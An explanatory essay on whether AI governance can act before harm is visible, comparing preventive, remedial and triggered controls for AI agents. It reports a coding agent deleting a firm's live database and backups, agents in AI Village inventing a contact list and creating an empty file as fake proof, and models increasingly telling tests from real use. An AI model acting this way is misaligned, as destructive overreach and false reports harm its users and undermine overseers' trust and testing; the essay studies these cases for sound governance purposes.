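# Can AI governance act before harm is visible? Preventive and remedial controls for AI agents

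## The timing question and the terms it needs

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and internal controls that governments, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI use to try to limit the harm it does. It includes statutes that forbid some uses of AI, and company rules such as one that bars software from moving money without a manager's approval. A long-running dispute in the field is whether governance must wait until harm is visible, and whether acting then is too late. Safety rules in other industries have often followed an accident too serious to ignore. Some legal scholars think AI rules should also follow visible harm, since rules written against imagined harms may miss the real ones. Others think waiting is unsafe for AI, especially for AI agents, which can do damage faster than people can respond.

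### Why agents leave less time

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with little human direction. A chatbot asked how to tidy up a database returns text. Nothing happens to the database until a person reads the text and acts on it, so that reading works as a safety check, even if nobody planned it. An agent given the same job connects to the database and issues the commands itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It attributes the extra risk from agents to people having fewer chances to step in before a failure causes harm. When several agents work together, an error can also pass from one to the next.

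An April 2026 case shows how quickly an AI agent can cause harm. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that the agent sent a single command to the cloud provider, whose system allowed that command to wipe the backups too. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards, however promptly, could not have prevented the deletion.

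An organisation can restore the human check with a "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person reviews and approves each action before the software executes it. But approval takes time, and requiring it for every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

### The response delay

The response delay is the time from the start of a problem until a working control is in force. It runs through six events:

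1. A problem starts.
2. It leaves a sign that someone could observe.
3. Someone recognises that the sign means trouble.
4. Someone traces the trouble to its cause.
5. Someone with authority decides what to do.
6. A control takes effect.

Each event ordinarily waits for the one before it, so the delay is the sum of the five gaps between them, and time lost in any gap postpones everything that follows. Suppose a retailer's agent starts paying 50 refunds a day twice over. The duplicates appear in the ledger at once. The finance team spots them on day 4, engineers trace them to the agent on day 6, a manager decides on day 7 to withdraw its permission to pay, and the change goes live on day 8, after 400 wrong payments. Now let the finance team check the ledger only once a month and spot the duplicates on day 30. The engineers and the manager work exactly as fast as before, yet the control arrives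 on day 34, after 1,700 wrong payments. Cutting the manager's decision from a day to an hour would barely change that total. (The example also assumes that the damage grows steadily. A problem that copies itself from agent to agent grows faster the longer it runs, so the same lost days cost more.)

The order is not rigid. Someone can switch an agent off without tracing what went wrong, although the fault will still be there when the agent is switched back on. The last step may also need several attempts. Bengio and colleagues define the observe-orient-decide-act cycle as a scheme for making decisions under changing conditions, in which people watch the result of each action and then repeat the cycle. If the first fix fails, everyone has to return to the signs with less time left to act.

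Harm is visible once someone able to act has detected it and recognised it as harm. The retailer's double payments were in the ledger from the first day, but they became visible only on day 4, or day 30. A warning sign is an observable event that comes before a harm and could have prompted action, such as a test run in which the same agent paid a dummy customer twice.

### Preventive, remedial and triggered controls

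A preventive control is in force before a given harm occurs and is meant to make that harm less likely or less severe. Limits on permissions are the clearest example, since an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, however badly it misreads its instructions. A remedial control starts after someone has detected a harm or failure and is meant to stop it, repair it or compensate for it. Restoring lost data and awarding damages in court are both remedial.

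A triggered control is a measure that people agree on in advance and that takes effect when a measurement reaches a stated level or a stated event occurs. The retailer might arrange for all payments to freeze whenever refunds reach double their usual daily number. People in AI policy often call these arrangements if-then commitments. The measurement can be much cruder than a count of errors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, discusses thresholds such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of people who use it. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to disclose information or submit to outside assessment.

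These controls differ in how much of the response delay remains once a problem has started. A preventive control that works leaves none. With a triggered control, people have already made the decision and perhaps installed the mechanism, so most of the remaining delay is the wait for the measurement to cross its threshold. A remedial control can leave all of the delay, though it need not, because people can also prepare for repair. They had not prepared for the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released by accident in 1988. It halted about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, recounts that there were no alerts, no emergency teams and no agency watching for such events. The first Computer Emergency Response Team was set up afterwards.

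Acting quickly has a drawback with each kind of control. A preventive control imposes a burden every day, even when nothing would have gone wrong, and someone has to foresee the harm well enough to design the control. A triggered control depends on choosing the right measure, so Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change its threshold.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

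The problem of when to act is much older than AI agents. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and costly.

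Collingridge did not think the situation was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument, which is largely about how to stay able to correct mistakes. He advised keeping several technical options open rather than depending on one, choosing designs whose performance suffers little from error, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change course with than one with a few very large units and expensive specialised infrastructure. This advice is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict a technology's effects in detail.

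The legal article *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation that the extreme version of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible, is wrong. One reason is that a new technology need not bring a new kind of risk. A novel factory process still emits known substances, and regulators know how those behave. Some agent failures also involve familiar risks. System administrators knew long before 2026 that an account with too many permissions can destroy a database, so the knowledge needed to prevent the PocketOS deletion already existed. But the article also lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the cases that regulators have found hardest, and general-purpose AI fits that description.

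The article's second reason for optimism is that control has often lagged and then caught up. Millions of cars were on the roads, for example, before anyone cleaned up their exhaust. Catching up late counts as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Much of the argument about AI agents therefore depends on whether their harms will mostly build up while regulators learn, as exhaust fumes did, or happen as quickly as the deletion of a database in nine seconds.

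The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. As the writer Larry Downes put it in 2009, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, some AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computation when it answers. A training threshold may miss those improvements.

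Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), calls the Collingridge dilemma "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem, with more stress on social causes and a built-in preference for early control. Others distinguish the two. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, treats them as separate pressures on government, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as worsening the dilemma.

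The separation seems right. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to write while the technology was young, and it would still face entrenched interests later. If instead everyone understood a technology's dangers from the first day but parliament needed five years to act, the law would be slow even though nobody was ignorant. Faster procedures therefore help with the pacing problem, while the dilemma calls for better foresight or for technology that stays easy to change.

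### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use a third term for policymakers' predicament, the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act on thin evidence risk adopting measures that are ineffective or even harmful, and those measures can become entrenched. Waiting for conclusive evidence, however, may leave society exposed to serious harm.

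The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma but involves different consequences. Collingridge's concern is that a government that acts late will find the technology hard to change, whereas in the evidence dilemma people are harmed while the government waits, even if the technology remains easy to change. The evidence dilemma also includes the damage a premature rule can do.

Policymakers can have some evidence before anyone comes to harm, though seldom as much as they would like, so waiting for evidence is not the same as waiting for harm. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy draws on observed harms and also on modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A failure in a laboratory provides evidence without harming anyone, but weaker evidence than a failure in use. Bengio and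 colleagues report that results from before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves afterwards, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, makes a similar point in Computer Weekly, saying that testing before release matters but is not enough.

### Visible anywhere, or visible to you

People who want early safeguards sometimes compare them to vaccines. The comparison is useful only if it is exact. A vaccine is meant to protect people who are not yet ill, but scientists usually develop it after they have seen the disease in others.

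"After harm is visible" can mean after harm is visible anywhere or after it is visible to you. Much of what we know about governance comes from some first failure, so governance as a whole often does wait for harm. But a particular company or country need not wait for a failure of its own. Any new limit on what PocketOS's agent could delete was a remedy for PocketOS, but the same limit was preventive for another firm that set it after reading the news. The other firm's limit is a vaccine-style control, meaning a preventive control applied to systems not yet affected and based on a failure that someone has already seen or demonstrated.

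This works only if other firms learn of the first harm, which is part of the case for systems in which companies report the harms they find. Other firms also need enough time to install the control before the problem reaches them. Shared technology can remove that time, because if every firm's agent fails at once, no firm has an earlier case to learn from. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now underlie applications across many sectors, so one fault can appear in all of them.

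A vaccine-style control also does not protect the first victim. That is tolerable when the first victim is a startup with a 30-hour outage, but it would not be if the first case were a national disaster. Only controls that people had built from tests or reasoning, before anyone had seen the harm, could help in that case.

### Three positions

The prevent-first position is that the main safety work should come before harm. Data Protection Report's *How to approach governance of AI agents* (2026) calls after-the-fact detection "the wrong layer to lean on" for agents, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends the European Union's AI Act as a law that acts early enough to prevent harm. The opposing position is that law should respond to observed harm, because, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues, more often than not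 the instinct to legislate "outruns its justification". The third position is that governments and companies should prepare their measures now and let them take effect only at triggers they have agreed in advance.

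## The case for controls before harm is visible

Supporters of preventive controls object that waiting for proof of harm assumes proof will arrive in time for every serious risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) think that it won't. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to a very high bar, such as the one California's governor invoked in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. They argue that with such a bar, governments will neglect the same kinds of risk every time.

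### Risks that leave little evidence

Companies sometimes keep evidence of failures to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report, so outside researchers could not learn which technical or management choices had led to the fault.

Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily count how often a language model makes openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and can train it to stop, but the model may still link that group with worse traits in ways that are much harder to detect. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) makes a related criticism, that the EU AI Act's focus on measurable risks leaves out slow damage to public debate.

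Rare disasters are the hardest case because a good safety record is weak evidence that they won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that those flights helped engineers to discount safety warnings. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a live database once in every 10,000 tasks, a firm that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion. The firm might then reasonably conclude that the agent is safe.

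Who produces the evidence also matters. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Statements about performance in those papers far outnumbered statements about users' rights or ethics. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 contributors of papers to a leading AI conference in 2023, and any of them might have to obey the rules that the research informs.

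Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in older disputes. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues present both remarks alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

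The comparison with tobacco shows that demanding more proof can be a way to cause delay, but it is a weaker guide to whether any particular AI risk is real. Researchers had already linked smoking to cancer by 1965, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing findings. For some AI risks, nobody has gathered the findings yet. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a lobbyist. Their practical proposal still makes sense despite the weakness in the analogy, because it is a plan for gathering the missing evidence.

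### Rules that produce evidence

The proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule early, because process rules improve understanding.

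Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and would protect whistleblowers. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks themselves, pay for an independent assessment, monitor their systems after release and report incidents. They would also record their security measures, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a system down. Courts could then compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed had given courts the power to make this comparison.

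Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A firm that documents its risks honestly is therefore worse off than a rival that doesn't, unless the law requires both to keep records.

This is also the best available reply to the serious objection that early rules may lock in the wrong design. A law that prescribes a particular safety technique can force every developer to keep using it long after something better exists. A duty to report incidents depends much less on how the technology works, so it is likely to remain useful when the technology changes.

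The reply is only partial, because regulators must still decide whom a process rule covers. Many proposals use thresholds of development cost or training computation. Casper and colleagues admit that these are poor proxies for risk, but they consider the downside negligible because some companies would merely do paperwork that regulators never meant them to do. They don't count the opposite error, in which a dangerous system falls below the threshold. Its developer then has no paperwork to do, and regulators may take the system's absence from the register as reassurance.

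Process rules also prevent fairly little harm on their own. They reveal warning signs sooner and make causes easier to trace, which shortens the response delay. But an agent can still delete a database even if its developer has followed every reporting rule. Supporters of early controls need another argument to justify restraint as well as record-keeping, and economists have supplied one.

### The economic argument for gradual adoption

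Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but may be disastrous. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

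A sector should switch, in this model, once

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that a sector using the technology cannot abandon it. The last term is the value, in today's money, of everything the sector would lose by being stuck with the technology.

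Each year without a disaster is weak evidence against one, so μ, the probability of disaster, falls and more sectors can safely switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

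They compare a technology that raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6% with one that raises it to 3.8%. One might expect society to adopt the better technology sooner. Solving their condition with their numbers gives the following shares of sectors that should be using it:

| | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| After 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| Full adoption | about 40 years | almost 60 years |

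The more productive technology is slightly ahead at first and then falls well behind. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable, provided that no disaster spoils it, that a few years' delay matters relatively little.

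This result depends on several assumptions. The damage must be larger than the technology's output; where it is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth makes *faster* adoption optimal. The result depends even more on some sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could always do so, η and the right-hand side of the condition would both be zero, and there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was better. The 60-year figure is also sensitive to the numbers chosen, because 3.8% growth is very close to the model's 4% discount rate, and optimal adoption drops towards zero as the two rates converge. I would not want anyone to plan around 60 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman also urge caution in interpreting their results.

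In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because each considers only the damage it would suffer itself. A tax on use can correct this if the government can set a separate rate for each sector. If it can't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a later date and letting companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. The regulator has to know roughly in which sectors the damage would be greatest, but not what form it would take.

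### When harm shows only in use

The model's assumption most open to challenge is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the chance of discovering a harm depend on how widely people use the technology. The case for waiting can then fail. Suppose that a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each, and that one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful. The expected result of the first period is a loss of 0.2. If the technology proves harmful, society drops it. If it proves harmless, which has a 60% chance,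 society gains a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected gain from that period is 0.6. Trying the technology is therefore better than never trying it by 0.4 in expectation, ignoring the small discount for having to wait.

The last step holds only if society can abandon the technology. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, someone who expects the technology to be worthwhile should adopt it more slowly, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Someone who expects it to do more harm than good may still want a small trial to gain information.

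So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both treat reversibility as central, but they differ on whether people can discover harms without widespread use. For AI agents, the answer surely depends on the harm. A developer can use a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, to discover that an agent misreads an instruction. It is much harder to find out in a sandbox how thousands of agents from different firms will behave when they interact.

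In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both ways of learning at once. They study a regulator who doesn't know how quickly a company is learning about the dangers of its own product, or how much the company disregards harm to others. They prove that the rule that performs best in the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. The cap stops a reckless company from scaling up faster. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap is usually waiting for information, which benefits the public too. Because the cap can change, this rule is also less open to the objection about locking in the wrong design. But the regulator must be able to measure the scale of use and enforce the limit absolutely.

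The counterpart for a single organisation is staged release, in which an agent first handles a few customers or low-value jobs and gets more only after a period without trouble. Staged release doesn't prevent the first failure, but it keeps that failure small and leaves everyone else unharmed. The organisation has to know beforehand which warning signs to look for and how long they take to appear, and the method works poorly for harms that appear only at scale or after a long delay. Businesses have a commercial reason to use it anyway. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of corporate investment in AI, treats a pilot as a limited payment that lets a company learn about its own organisation while keeping the option to stop.

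### Limits that hold whatever goes wrong

Some controls work even when nobody has foreseen the failure, which makes much of the disagreement about foresight less important. Narrow permissions, for instance, limit what an agent can do whether it fails because of a misread instruction, a malicious email or a fault that nobody has yet described.

Data Protection Report recommends that organisations set an agent's permitted tools and connections in ordinary program code before it starts work, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. If that output alone determines which tools the agent may use, the agent will eventually use one in a way nobody wanted. The article compares such limits to the control systems on modern airliners, which let pilots use their judgement but stop them from banking or climbing too steeply.

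The organisation must know beforehand what the job requires and what each permission allows. It is easy to misjudge what a permission allows. A firm in PocketOS's position could have approved the delete command without realising that it would delete the backups too. Agents that create other agents add a further difficulty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that a new agent should generally receive only some of the permissions of the agent that created it. The report also recommends a rule that companies have long applied to their staff, under which nobody can both start and approve an important transaction.

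Narrow permissions make agents less flexible. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly keep their customer-facing agents to narrow, repetitive work, such as extracting details from submitted documents, and accept that these agents are worse at solving unusual problems. These limits will frustrate an organisation that wants an agent because it can work out for itself how to do a task.

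Limits on spending and volume are cruder, but for some purposes better. If an agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day, and its owner takes eight days to notice a fault and stop it, the fault can cost at most $16,000 in payments, the daily limit multiplied by the response delay. A business can set such a limit without predicting the fault, as long as it can estimate how much it can afford to lose and how much the agent needs for legitimate work. Limits also give slower controls time to work. However, they restrict only what somebody has thought to count. A cap on the number of commands would not have protected PocketOS, where a single command caused the damage.

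Agent identity and logging belong with these controls, though they don't prevent harm by themselves. An identity ties each action to a particular agent and to the person or firm it acted for, and a log records what the agent did. Together they help investigators trace the cause of a problem faster once someone notices it. The organisation must install them before the problem starts, because logging can't capture past actions. When several agents share a job, Reid and colleagues advise recording both each message and how each agent interpreted it, so that investigators can find where an error entered.

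Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. In 2025 one agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues think a label showing who had made the file, and from what evidence, would have distinguished it from a genuine one. They also point out that identity is limited as a deterrent, because an agent may exist for only a few minutes and has nothing to lose comparable to the job an employee risks by ignoring the rules.

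### Putting someone in charge of safety

For that reason, Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, the business process it carries out, and the limits placed on it. This sounds like ordinary good management, and there is now experimental evidence that a similar measure works *among* agents and that some equally sensible measures don't.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Anthropic's Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents built the program from 400 patient records, and the researchers scored it on another 100. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so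 the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and nobody else would bring the average cost across all 100 to $1,445.

Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

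Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, which shrank to 4 once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour within them.

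They then tested ways to make the teams' programs safer. One was a safety lead, a coding agent that had to make sure the whole system met its safety goal and was allowed to change any file. Another was a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to every coder. The researchers repeated the exercise with a second program, which recommended news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

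| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. Combining the lead and the document worked best among the team measures on both programs. The document seems to work differently from the lead, since it did not make agents test the program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it encouraged agents to make more cautious choices in their own part of the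 work.

The sepsis result is impressive, but I'd put less weight on the ethics lead alone because it achieved almost nothing in the recommender task, where diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap. A third exercise, writing consulting proposals, was more encouraging. With Opus 4.1, the model that showed a clear gap there, teams with an independent ethics lead wrote proposals that scored above the single agent's. But all the models came from one developer, and every main task forced a choice between safety and a business goal. A "safer" sepsis program also treats more people and costs more.

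Even so, the safety lead needed very little foresight, because nobody had to predict which part of the program would fail. Someone had to state what outcome counted as safe, and one agent needed both the duty to check for it and the power to act.

### Testing before release, and other controls that need a known failure

Testing before release is the preventive control most people think of first, and it requires more knowledge than any other. It can stop a developer from releasing a system with a particular fault, but only if the testers thought to look for that fault, built a setting realistic enough for it to appear, and agreed on what would count as failing.

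Considerable evidence supports the objection that such tests predict real behaviour poorly. Bengio and colleagues report the general problem, and *Aligning AI Teams* shows a more specific one. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis program and the smallest, about 3 points, on the recommender. A firm that tested only single agents could not have predicted how a team would behave, and a reassuring result on one team task would not have held for the other.

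The tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly reflected their general capability. Gans describes a limit that better benchmarks will not remove. Laboratory tests can show what a system does directly, but not how people will change their behaviour once it is in use. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have much wider effects after millions of people have adapted to it.

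Testing is still useful, since a fault does far less damage in a test than in a hospital. A failed test is a sound reason to hold a system back or narrow its permissions, but a pass shows only that testers did not find the faults they looked for. An organisation that removes its spending caps after a pass gives up protection against faults they did not look for.

Some narrower controls also depend on a known failure and can be very effective against it. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating, for example by withholding information or not asking for clarification. They propose replacing free text between agents with a fixed form. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on a plain-text request that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes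 the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty boxes for airport and cabin class make the agent stop and ask. Any firm can adopt the form without first experiencing the failure itself, which makes it a vaccine-style control. The form will always catch a missing airport, but it won't detect one that the chatbot has filled in incorrectly.

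## The case for responding to harm once it is observed

Supporters of remedial controls think that, for most AI failures, nobody knows what to guard against until people are using the system. For example, a firm would know to make its agents fill in a booking form only after somebody noticed agents leaving out the departure airport. On this view, rules written earlier tend to guard against the wrong failure and keep useful products off the market.

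### What real use reveals

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why harms from an AI system are hard to foresee. The system's performance depends on where people use it, the data it relies on keeps changing, and several companies may have helped build it. Even a thorough list of risks will therefore miss harms that arise only once the system is in use.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. It describes a tool for predicting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis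 the doctor had already made. The tool would have met a rule that required only a high score in the developer's own tests.

Early rules can also do harm that is hard to see. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. If a regulator blocks a good diagnostic tool, a patient it would have saved never finds out, whereas a patient injured by a bad tool can complain and sue. Thierer's point is that regulating on little evidence hides certain benefits, much as Casper and colleagues worry that requiring strong evidence first hides certain harms.

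A rule that is well aimed at first can also become too broad. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a threshold set to cover today's few most advanced models will later apply to far more, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply.

A real case gives a court an injured person, a sequence of events and documents the defendant must hand over. The judge decides only that dispute, so a mistake usually does less damage than a mistaken statute, and a higher court can correct it. Legislators have often learned from real cases too. For example, they passed drug laws after medicines had killed people.

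### Where supporters of remedy disagree

Thierer mostly relies on existing law, such as negligence, contract and consumer protection, along with insurance and the reputational damage that scandals do to companies. But he accepts some precaution for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, an idea they borrow from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, meaning steps people take before a harm to limit the damage when it comes. They also favour giving AI systems only the permissions they need, which is a preventive control. They oppose restricting who may have powerful models, because such a policy concentrates power and leaves society with weak defences if it fails.

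They are confident because, they argue, organisations adopt AI slowly even though its methods may advance quickly. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which they say leaves time to learn. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they added that by "normal" they don't mean trivial or predictable.

The claim about speed is more plausible for hospitals than for PocketOS, where an agent could reach the live database without approval from any regulator or safety board. A few firms can move very fast even when adoption is slow on average. If those firms bear the damage themselves, others can learn from it without being harmed, but the argument is much weaker when the damage falls on outsiders.

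Tran also starts from the limits of prevention but has far less faith in the courts, because someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to prove what went wrong or who was responsible. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. Similar problems arose in a real dispute when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, and the claim never went ahead.

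Tran looks to stronger remedies, such as compensation funds and strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Thierer would leave much of the present system alone, while Tran thinks it would fail many of the people who need it.

### The remedial controls in order

When an agent goes wrong, the people responsible for it normally work through seven steps. The case of the retailer whose agent pays refunds twice illustrates them.

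**Detect.** Staff have to notice the wrong payments, and automatic monitoring helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are wrong, and a monitor flags 95% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Staff receive about 219 alerts, of which 19 are real. When about eleven in twelve alerts are false, people soon stop checking them closely. They may also trust the machine too much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer.

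To contain the harm, the retailer pauses the agent and holds back anything the agent has passed to other systems. But an abrupt stop can cause new problems. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, it may pay again when somebody restarts it.

Pausing one agent achieves little if a copy of it, or another agent it created, still has a key to the payment system. Someone has to revoke every key, which requires a list of them. Some access tokens also keep working until they expire, even after their owner has closed the account.

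Engineers can roll the system back to an earlier state. They need a backup that the agent could not reach, and restoring last night's copy erases today's legitimate work unless they have a log from which to repeat it. They can restore only what they control. For example, the retailer can correct its ledger, but it has to ask its customers to return the money.

When an organisation notifies others of a leak, customers can change their passwords and other firms can check for the same fault. European data protection law generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach.

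**Compensate.** The organisation, or its insurer, pays the people who lost out. This works best for losses that were financial to begin with.

The retailer might **correct the design** by giving every refund a unique number, so that the payment system rejects a second request. This prevents future losses but doesn't recover the money already lost. Sometimes correction means destroying the product. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete models it had built from users' photos.

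### Harms that remain after repair

How much these steps can restore depends on the harm.

| Harm | What repair can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refunds | Recover the money | Staff time and some unpaid debts |
| Deleted database with a separate backup | Restore the data | The outage and any work since the last backup |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Anything a thief has already taken |
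| Leaked medical history | Make known holders delete it, and pay the patient | Copies that nobody can trace |
| Released model weights | Stop distributing them | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Death | Pay the family and protect other users | The death |

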